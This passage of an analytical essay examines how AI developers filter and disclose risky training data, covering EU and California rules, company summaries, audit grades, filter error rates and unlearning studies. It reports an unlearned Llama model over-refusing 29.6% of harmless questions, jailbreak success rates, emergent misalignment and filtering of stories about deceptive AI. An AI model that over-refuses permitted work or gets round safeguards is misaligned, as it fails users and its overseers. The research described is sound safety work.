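| Small toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to popular web pages | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list removed mentions of women at almost twice the rate of mentions of men, while the Perspective API showed hardly any difference between the two. The two quality filters removed far more text and affected men more. These figures cover only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, so they may not hold for private individuals. But they show that "we filtered harmful and low-quality content" could describe filters with opposite effects.

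### What developers must disclose by law

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what developers have to publish in the EU. Developers have had to comply for new models since August 2025, and they have until August 2027 for older ones. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

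Copyright takes up much of the template. Developers must state whether they licensed works from rightsholders, name their crawlers, and list the largest 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. They must also describe how they respected opt-outs. EU law lets developers copy works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out.

A separate box covers the removal of illegal content. The Commission's examples are child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and the unauthorised use of protected works. Developers would therefore describe how they remove pirated novels in the same box as how they remove child sexual abuse material, and how they handle novelists' opt-outs in the box before it. A general description is enough, and developers need not reveal trade secrets.

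There is no box for reporting the removal of personal data. Developers must state whether they trained on users' conversations or on data from their other products, and may mention personal data when they describe a dataset. The Commission notes that developers must still give people the information required by data protection law. The patient who posts on a health forum as "bluebird72" would probably find the list of domains most useful, because she could look for her forum in it.

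Developers don't have to mention lawful abuse, hazardous knowledge or stories about deceptive AI. They could describe filters for this material in an optional box for other information, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all left it blank or marked it not applicable in the summaries discussed below.

The template also accepts broad ranges instead of exact figures, which Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the largest corpus in it could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

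California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a general description of their training data. They must state whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether they cleaned the data and, if so, why. The law treats copyright and privacy separately, but a developer can answer both briefly. *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, a commentary, objects that the law requires developers to disclose details such as when they first used a dataset, but not whether the data include child sexual abuse material or information about biological weapons.

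### How four companies completed the template

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, groups the most together. In the box for copyright opt-outs, Google lists deduplication, safety filtering, quality filtering and compliance with robots.txt, the file that website operators use to opt out. Google adds that it may filter out pornography, violence and child sexual abuse material. The only parts relevant to opt-outs are robots.txt and Google-Extended, a setting that lets publishers keep their pages out of training for some Gemini products.

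Google repeats its sentences about safety filtering in the box for illegal content and does not mention pirated works there. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* contains nearly the same wording, so the company probably reused a standard description.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is more specific. OpenAI's crawler follows robots.txt, and the company also looks for opt-outs that apply to pages in public datasets, which its crawler may never have visited. It consults the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets when deciding which sites to exclude. These measures suit copyright because they depend on where a text came from. OpenAI describes a separate process for reducing personal information. For illegal content, it says its screening "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files.

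Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, has one sentence on illegal content, which lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" without linking any of them to a type of content. Anthropic covers personal data in a separate notice, where it says that its crawler does not open password-protected pages. In an archived version of the notice, it also says that it trains its models to respect privacy. Neither measure would keep a leaked medical record posted on an open page out of the training data.

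Meta disclosed the least about copyright. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the Muse Spark model covers opt-outs only with a link to a page about Meta's crawlers. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta has not signed the EU's code of practice, which includes commitments to respect opt-outs.

The table summarises what the four companies state about each kind of data in these documents.

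| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | General safety filter | Nothing specific | May remove pornography and violence | Nothing specific |
| Copyrighted works | Follows opt-outs, avoids some piracy sites | Follows opt-outs "where appropriate", respects paywalls | Follows opt-outs | Link to a page on crawlers |
| Personal data | Filter to reduce it | Limits on the crawler, training to respect privacy | Privacy policy for users' data | Link to privacy information |
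| Hazardous knowledge | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Text that may teach deception | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Illegal content | May use keywords, hash-matching and classifiers | Filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking | May remove child sexual abuse material | Unspecified "proactive measures" |

None of the four gives a threshold or a success rate for any kind of data. Readers can't tell, for example, whether OpenAI's filter for personal information catches nearly every phone number in the corpus or only half of them.

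A company's summary may also omit some of its work on training data. Chen and colleagues built and tested a filter for weapons-related text at Anthropic, and Kutasov and colleagues wrote stories about admirable AIs to improve Claude's behaviour. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 mentions neither, so readers can't tell from it whether the filter or the stories were used in training Opus 5.

The template also makes it hard to report adding good examples, which worked better than filtering in Tice and colleagues' experiment. Developers must disclose artificial data in a different section from filtering, and they don't have to explain what the data is for. OpenAI volunteers that safety is one of several purposes of its artificial data, but gives no amounts.

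Developers must name any models on the market that generated their synthetic data. This could help outsiders trace traits that pass from one model to another through harmless-looking text. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic lists only general types, such as large language models, and adds that some were its own unreleased models.

### Material that is a crime to possess

"Illegal content" is itself a broad label. Child sexual abuse material differs from other risky data because knowingly possessing it is a crime in most countries, including the United States and all EU members. As with the pirated novel, a developer can break the law before any training begins. But the developer could have bought a licence for the novel or might defend its use as fair, and neither option exists for child sexual abuse material.

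Common treatments for other data are therefore inadequate. Deduplication would leave one copy of an illegal image in the corpus, and so would diluting it in a larger corpus, which Wei and colleagues recommend for sensitive text. Training the model to refuse requests for such images wouldn't remove the stored file. A filter for these images is also harder to check than a toxicity filter, because staff can't freely look through the deleted material.

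Hash-matching avoids some of these problems. A program calculates a short code, or hash, from each file and compares it with the hashes of images that investigators or child protection organisations have already identified. The developer needs only the list of hashes, not the images. The method can't recognise new images, and building a classifier to do so is hard because few organisations may lawfully hold the training examples. Anthropic has described work on hash-matching as part of wider efforts to keep out child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

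Terrorist content needs more judgement, because the EU's rules on it mainly concern spreading it to the public and exempt material published for education, journalism or research. A newspaper may lawfully quote a recruitment video in an article about how groups attract members. A filter that removed every document containing the quotation would also remove the article.

If the five documents from the first developer's crawl were in an EU corpus, the pirated novel would clearly fall under the Commission's heading of illegal content. The leaked medical record might, and so might the slurs in the forum post, depending on national law. The virus paper and the story about the deceptive AI would not, so a developer could remove all illegal content and still train on both.

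### The August 2026 audit

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab examined how well developers had complied with the EU rules. They published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) five days after enforcement began. They found 39 summaries, graded 38, and believed that another 20 models should have had one. Most summaries got a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness.

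Wording such as "may use" drew complaints because it leaves readers unsure whether a company took a measure at all. No developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template requires a list of domains. A patient therefore could not check whether her forum was crawled, and a novelist could not check for the pirate site that carried her book. Developers also rarely explained how they handled people's requests about their data. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention child sexual abuse material in its answer on illegal content. xAI may still have removed such material, but a company that had done so would have good reason to mention it.

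The grades are weaker evidence of how developers treat data than they may seem, because the method described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) assesses the published summaries, not the filters themselves. In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5, the lab gave the section on data processing 90% for transparency, the highest score of any section, although that section has only one sentence on illegal content. Publicly available data sources scored 36%. Anthropic's overall C is therefore due more to vague descriptions of its data sources than to vague descriptions of its filtering.

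AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, with 46 still missing. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra and Google's for Gemini 3 Pro both have a C+ for transparency. Google's has a C for usefulness and OpenAI's has a D+, even though OpenAI distinguishes its measures more clearly. The grades cover much more than filtering, so they are a poor guide to which companies group their risks.

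Smaller open projects did best. Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative, has an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Stranisci and Hardmeier also praise the developers of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for checking how their toxicity classifier treats different dialects of English. They count OLMo's developers among the few who still publish their filtering scripts, which outsiders can run to see what the filter removes.

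In August, the lab had found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. Its list now includes Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek, whose DeepSeek-V4 has a D+ on both measures. Chinese developers, like American ones, evidently differ among themselves. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey, DeepSeek did not mention a harm filter in its report on DeepSeek-V3, while Alibaba used a toxicity classifier for Qwen.

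### Grouping on paper and grouping in practice

A company can describe several measures in one sentence and still carry them out separately. Google lists robots.txt compliance and safety filtering together, but they happen at different steps. Its crawler checks robots.txt before downloading a page, to decide whether to visit, while the safety filter can only run on a page that has been downloaded. Removing duplicates and redacting personal details in Beam's corpus also require different programs.

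A developer may also report categories separately but filter them together. OpenAI's answers are separate partly because the template has separate boxes for opt-outs and illegal content. OpenAI might still use a single classifier with one threshold for abusive text, sexual content and some illegal material, and it does not disclose enough to rule this out.

Companies also have reasons to be vague that are unrelated to how they filter. A detailed description might help competitors, people who want to get harmful text past the filter, or opponents in court. The AI Accountability Lab found that no summary mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

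The best-documented case of grouping in practice comes from research. Maini and colleagues' single safety scale would have led them to treat a leaked medical record like a page of hate speech. Outsiders can see this problem because the data and method are public. A company with a similar scale could have the same problem without anyone outside noticing.

Companies do separate some risks when they decide who may use a trained model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners who defend important software, and Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Both have the same parameters, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. But Anthropic's report on the two models mentions only "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" for the training data.

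The published evidence suggests that some developers report different risks together, but it doesn't show whether they also make decisions about them together. Poor reporting is a problem even if a company's filters are well designed. A patient checking whether a corpus contains her leaked record needs different information from a biosecurity researcher checking whether a model has learned how to grow a virus, and a general statement about safety filtering helps neither of them.

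## What happens when one filter, threshold or measure is applied to all five

Outsiders can work out what would happen if a company handled all five kinds of data the same way, even though they can't check whether it does. The table shows what each of six treatments, applied alone, would do to the five documents from the developer's crawl.

| Treatment | Abusive forum post | Pirated novel | Medical record | Virus paper | Story about a deceptive AI |
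|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Works only in bulk, and the model gets worse at recognising abuse | Too late to undo the download | Works if every copy goes | Works only if most papers on the subject go | Some effect in bulk |
| Deduplication | Almost none | Less memorization, but one pirated copy stays | Less memorization, but one copy stays | Almost none | Almost none, since retellings aren't duplicates |
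| Licence | None | Can solve the whole problem | None without the patient's consent | None | None |
| Differential privacy | Almost none | Less exact copying | Strong protection if the record appears once | Almost none for widely shared knowledge | Almost none |
| Adding counter-examples | Promising | None | None | No gain over filtering in the one test | Best result so far |
| Output filter | Works on a company's own servers | Less copying in the output | Hides the record but leaves it in the model | Works until someone gets round it | Weak, since a deceptive answer can look normal |

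Filtering comes closest to working for all five, which supports the objection that deleting a document before training happens before it can do any later harm. But a filter that runs on downloaded text can't undo the copying of the novel. Deleting a single forum post, virus paper or story changes almost nothing, so the developer has to delete the whole class of text it belongs to, and the result depends on how well the filter recognises that class.

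### The same filter on common and rare documents

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a filter catches 90% of the documents it is meant to find and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A developer runs a filter of this quality on a million documents to find toxic pages, then hazardous papers, then leaked medical records.

| Target | In the corpus | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
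| Toxic pages | 50,000 (5%) | 45,000 | 5,000 | 9,500 | 83% |
| Hazardous papers | 1,000 (0.1%) | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Leaked medical records | 100 (0.01%) | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

If b is the target's share of the corpus, the share of correct flags is

0.9b / (0.9b + 0.01(1 − b))

The filter is equally accurate in every row, and only b changes. To make 83% of the filter's flags for hazardous papers correct, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.02%.

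This matters most if people review the flagged documents. They would read about 12 documents to find one hazardous paper and 112 to find one medical record. If the filter deletes documents automatically, the low percentages are less alarming, because the developer loses only about 10,000 harmless documents, or 1% of the corpus, in each case.

False alarms about hazardous papers will fall mainly on ordinary biology. If half of the 9,990 false alarms came from a total of 20,000 ordinary biology papers, the model would lose about a quarter of those papers. Even low-quality pages may be worth keeping. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found evidence that, with enough computing power, no existing quality filter is likely to improve on training directly on Common Crawl. The experiments tested filtering for quality, not safety, but they suggest that false alarms do more harm to a developer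 with plenty of computing power.

### What the missed tenth means

The 5,000 toxic pages that the filter misses make up about 0.5% of the remaining corpus. They may do little harm, and might even help the model recognise abuse, though Li and colleagues didn't test proportions that small.

Each of the ten missed medical records exposes a patient, and catching the other 90 does not protect those ten patients. Pirated novels are similar. If a list of pirate sites keeps the crawler away from 450 of 500 pirated novels, each of the other 50 could still lead to a legal claim. At the roughly $3,000 a book that Anthropic paid in its settlement, those 50 would cost about $150,000.

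The 100 hazardous papers that the filter missed may be enough for a model to learn from. It may learn little about any subject if each paper covers a different one, but if they all describe one technique, it may learn that technique well. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment with English and Spanish stories, filtering became much less effective when even a few Spanish stories got through. Similarly, when Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some medical text, the first few errors weakened the filter sharply and further errors mattered less.

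Rathi and Radford also compensated for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold so that it removed almost all the medical text, along with much harmless text. Large enough models could still learn the harmless subjects from what was left, although the strictest filters made them somewhat worse at everything. This trade may be reasonable for hazardous knowledge, but it would be strange for toxic text, where the pages a filter misses may do no harm.

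When a filter targets stories about deceptive AI, the tenth it misses may matter less than the favourable stories about AI it removes by mistake. The two kinds of story share many words, and in Tice and colleagues' experiment, good examples improved behaviour more than filtering did.

### Five distortions

A developer who deletes individual documents in every case will often remove the wrong unit. For the medical record, the right unit is everything about one person, including posts under a nickname. For the novel, it is the work with its excerpts and near-copies, and for the virus paper, it is a whole subject. The difference between units is greatest for a model trained with differential privacy. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that removing one record's influence from such a model requires no change, while removing a whole subject would require a substantial one.

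Giving every category the same balance between misses and false alarms produces the wrong threshold. Suppose one document scores 0.6 for toxicity and another scores 0.6 for hazardous knowledge. A developer might sensibly keep the first and delete the second, but can't if both appear only as "harm: 0.6".

The same result can also be a success for one kind of data and a failure for another, so one test may not suit both. Triantafillou and colleagues describe another team's experiment in which models learned to stop giving a particular answer, but then gave paraphrases with the same information. This might be good enough for the novel, because copyright protects wording and not ideas, but it would be a failure for the virus paper, because a paraphrased method works as well as the original.

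A single claim that the data are "filtered" can give false assurance, even if it is true. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, points out that "0%" unsafe images in a training set means only that the labelling program found none. A model trained on real images from such a set still produced unsafe output 23.1% of the time. Further training on attractive pictures, all rated safe by four separate judges, raised the rate of unsafe output in the models tested. The researchers suspect that this training made the models more capable and realistic in general.

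Filtering also doesn't guarantee that a model will resist later training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that a model trained without any of the harmful data carries no information about that particular sample, but may still learn the subject quickly later, because safe data can also support the harmful task. In tests on O'Brien and colleagues' models, the researchers altered some parameters of the unfiltered model without changing its outputs, and it then relearned more slowly than the filtered one. This result covers only the training runs they tried, but it means that slow relearning doesn't prove a model was filtered.

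Readers may also overestimate what "safety" includes. Bengio and colleagues covered privacy, copyright and bias in the 2025 edition of their safety report but left them out of the 2026 edition. They had good reason to narrow the scope, and they disclosed the change in a note. A company that writes "we apply safety filtering" seldom states which risks it has left out.

Finally, treatments can work against each other. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages with email addresses inserted. Each address appeared only once, so deduplication could not have helped. They gave the model 25,000 prompts, deleted every address it revealed from the training data and trained again from the same starting point. The new model revealed addresses that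 the first one had not. It took four rounds before the same prompts produced no more addresses.

Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Models retrained without any deletions revealed fewer new addresses, so chance differences between training runs did not explain this. The newly exposed addresses had been close to being memorized from the start. If medical records behave the same way, deleting 90 of the 100 leaked records could make the other ten easier to extract.

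Adding data can have a similar effect. When Borkar and colleagues doubled the number of addresses, the number they could extract rose from 57 to 283. In a comparison with ten times as many addresses, they extracted over seven times as many of the original ones. Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger corpus, but this could make the data easier to extract if the extra text contains similar personal data. Some addresses became extractable only later in training, after the model had been trained on similar names, so a developer who tests for privacy only once may get a misleadingly good result.

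Other conflicts depend on the order in which a developer applies the treatments. If a developer added Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs and then ran the same team's word filter, the filter would delete many of the new documents, because they mention AI too.

### The practical case for one label

The simplest argument for a common label is that one pipeline takes fewer resources than five. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, and the classifier used 0.83% as much computing power as training. At that rate, five classifiers would use about 4%, which most developers could manage. Labelled examples are a bigger obstacle. Their classifier for one area of biology needed about 198,000 training documents, and a small open project might struggle to collect that many for each kind of risk.

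However, a general classifier also needs examples of each harm to recognise it, so a single label saves little of this work. It mostly avoids having to decide what to do with each kind of document, and skipping those decisions causes the distortions above.

The categories also overlap. The virus paper is probably under copyright, and a hateful post may reveal someone's diagnosis. A developer who sends each document to only one of five teams will overlook something. A document can instead carry several labels, whereas a single "harmful" label would hide which problems it has. If one label requires deletion, the developer can delete the document regardless of the others. Rewriting is harder because a civil version of the hateful post may still contain the diagnosis, so the developer must also check the new text for personal data.

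The most serious practical worry is that people can game categories or keep adding new ones indefinitely. A company could define hazardous knowledge so narrowly that its filter removes almost nothing. Critics could always demand another category, and a harm nobody has thought of would fit none of them. The EU's template gives this worry some support, because it has no box for hazardous knowledge or text about deceptive AI, and the four companies examined earlier disclosed nothing about either. A duty to report on all "harmful data" might have obliged them to disclose something.

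Broad labels are also easy to game, since a company that removes only pornography can truthfully claim to filter for safety. A developer can limit the number of categories by splitting one only when its parts need a different treatment, threshold or measure. By that rule, pornography and hate speech probably need separate categories, because Mendu and colleagues' classifier was far better at finding sexual content than hate and violence. Abuse about football and abuse about politics can probably share one. An "other" category can catch new harms if someone reads what ends up in it.

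### Evidence that models group harms together

The model might internally represent harms such as theft, bomb-making and hate speech as one thing. If it does, a single treatment could reduce them all, and separate treatments would be wasteful.

A model that unlearns instructions for theft can apparently lose instructions for making a bomb as well. The best evidence comes from *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which used 100 harmful requests with harmful answers to train two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to make such answers very unlikely. In one test, it combined 100 different harmful requests with ten handwritten jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. After the training, the jailbreaks' success rate fell from 67.8% to 0.8% for Llama and from 74.2% to 1.7% for Mistral.

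The researchers suggest that harmful answers have much in common. Many contain the same steps, such as using a false ID, or open with the same phrases, such as "Here's a plan", and they form a cluster in the model's internal activity. The models kept most of their useful knowledge and still gave detailed answers to at least 97% of harmless questions on related subjects, such as how a city's water supply works. But Llama became too cautious, refusing 29.6% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, up from 4%.

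In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that different kinds of harmful answers depend on shared parameters. They set to zero the parameters that contributed most to harmful answers but little to ordinary ones, which were only about 0.0005 to 0.001% of the total. Removing parameters identified from one kind of harm, such as writing malware, also greatly reduced harmful answers about others, including hate speech, adult content and physical harm.

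These strong results concern how models answer harmful requests more than what they learn from risky data. Orgad and colleagues found that harmful parameters were much easier to separate from useful ones after post-training. In OLMo 3 models saved at different stages of training, separation that did not depend on refusals appeared only once training on preferred answers began. The grouping therefore seems to come largely from teaching models to refuse, and it gives little reason to filter pretraining data with one tool.

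Removing the parameters for harmful answers also left much of the knowledge in place. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger, and further training on harmful examples largely restored their ability to answer. When the researchers tried the same method on factual knowledge, they could not separate it from other abilities. Removing those parameters also did not prevent emergent misalignment, which depended on a different set. That set was largely the same for bad medical, financial and sporting advice, so a model may have a few groups of harms rather than a single one.

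The effect in Zhang, Yang and colleagues' experiment was also weaker for some of the harms that matter here. When they attacked the treated Llama model with questions from 16 risk categories, many of the failures involved toxicity, discrimination or privacy. The researchers think subtle harms are hard to unlearn because they aren't tied to particular knowledge. For example, people could write many different articles denying an atrocity, while the steps for making a pipe bomb are fairly well defined.

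Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tested the claim more directly. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a method designed for hazardous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3%, while a method designed for toxicity reduced it by 6 to 24%. The second method worked on nine layers at once, because the direction that represents toxicity changes from layer to layer. Neither of their methods is a finished solution, since the one for hazardous knowledge failed on Llama and a 6% reduction in toxicity is small. But the comparison is good evidence that one unlearning method won't suit both problems.

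None of these experiments tested copyright. Orgad and colleagues included requests for help violating someone's privacy, but that is different from a model reciting a patient's record. It therefore seems sensible to use a shared safeguard against harmful requests in post-training but treat the data separately.

### Shared tools with separate decisions

A developer could run one detection tool over the corpus and still decide separately what to do with each kind of document. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) trained a single model to apply many labelling schemes for hateful, misogynistic and offensive text. The model did well on most of them, and on some related categories it beat separate models because it could learn from both sets of examples. It sometimes confused hateful language with merely offensive language, which matters if the developer wants to delete only the hateful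 text.

A developer can use one tool without applying the same policy to every category. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) used a single detector that blocked several kinds of harmful text, then prompted it to allow toxic text. When the prompt contained few other examples, one or two toxic examples relabelled as harmless were enough. The detector became less likely to allow toxic text as the number of other examples grew, so a developer would need to check that each category follows its own rule.

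This arrangement works well for toxic text, hazardous knowledge and personal details with a recognisable form, but badly where the words don't reveal the problem. No detector can distinguish a bought copy of a novel from a pirated one by its text, or find anything wrong with the lists of numbers that gave a model a strong preference for cats. In these cases, the developer needs a record of each document's source, its licence and which model wrote it, if any. That record could also hold the detector's scores. It would help if a patient asked years later for her data to be erased, although someone would still have to find the posts she wrote under a nickname.

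Using one detector for all five categories also means that a single weakness can affect several of them. If the detector can't process a particular dialect or language, it may miss abuse, personal data and hazardous methods written in it. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that different filters remove very different text, and warn that choosing one means overlooking some sources of harm. A developer could reduce this risk by checking a sample of documents with a second, unrelated tool.

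### Which objections hold

The first premise, that the harms arise at different places, holds even though a document can fall into several categories. A developer can infringe copyright by copying a paper that also helps a terrorist years later, but these are still two harms with two remedies.

The second premise is more defensible as a requirement that a treatment change enough of something the harm depends on. Requiring the treatment to act where the harm arises is too strong, because filtering training data happens long before anyone misuses a model and can still prevent some misuse by keeping the knowledge out. Deleting one virus paper fails because the knowledge doesn't depend on that paper. Filtering the output doesn't resolve the novelist's complaint because the copying has already happened.

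The third premise holds for reporting, but there is little evidence that developers also make decisions under shared labels. The conclusion therefore applies only when a shared label leads a developer to use the same threshold, test or method for different kinds of data. A company that calls five well-designed processes "safety filtering" isn't mishandling the data, but readers of its report can't tell whether the processes share only the label or the threshold, test or method as well.
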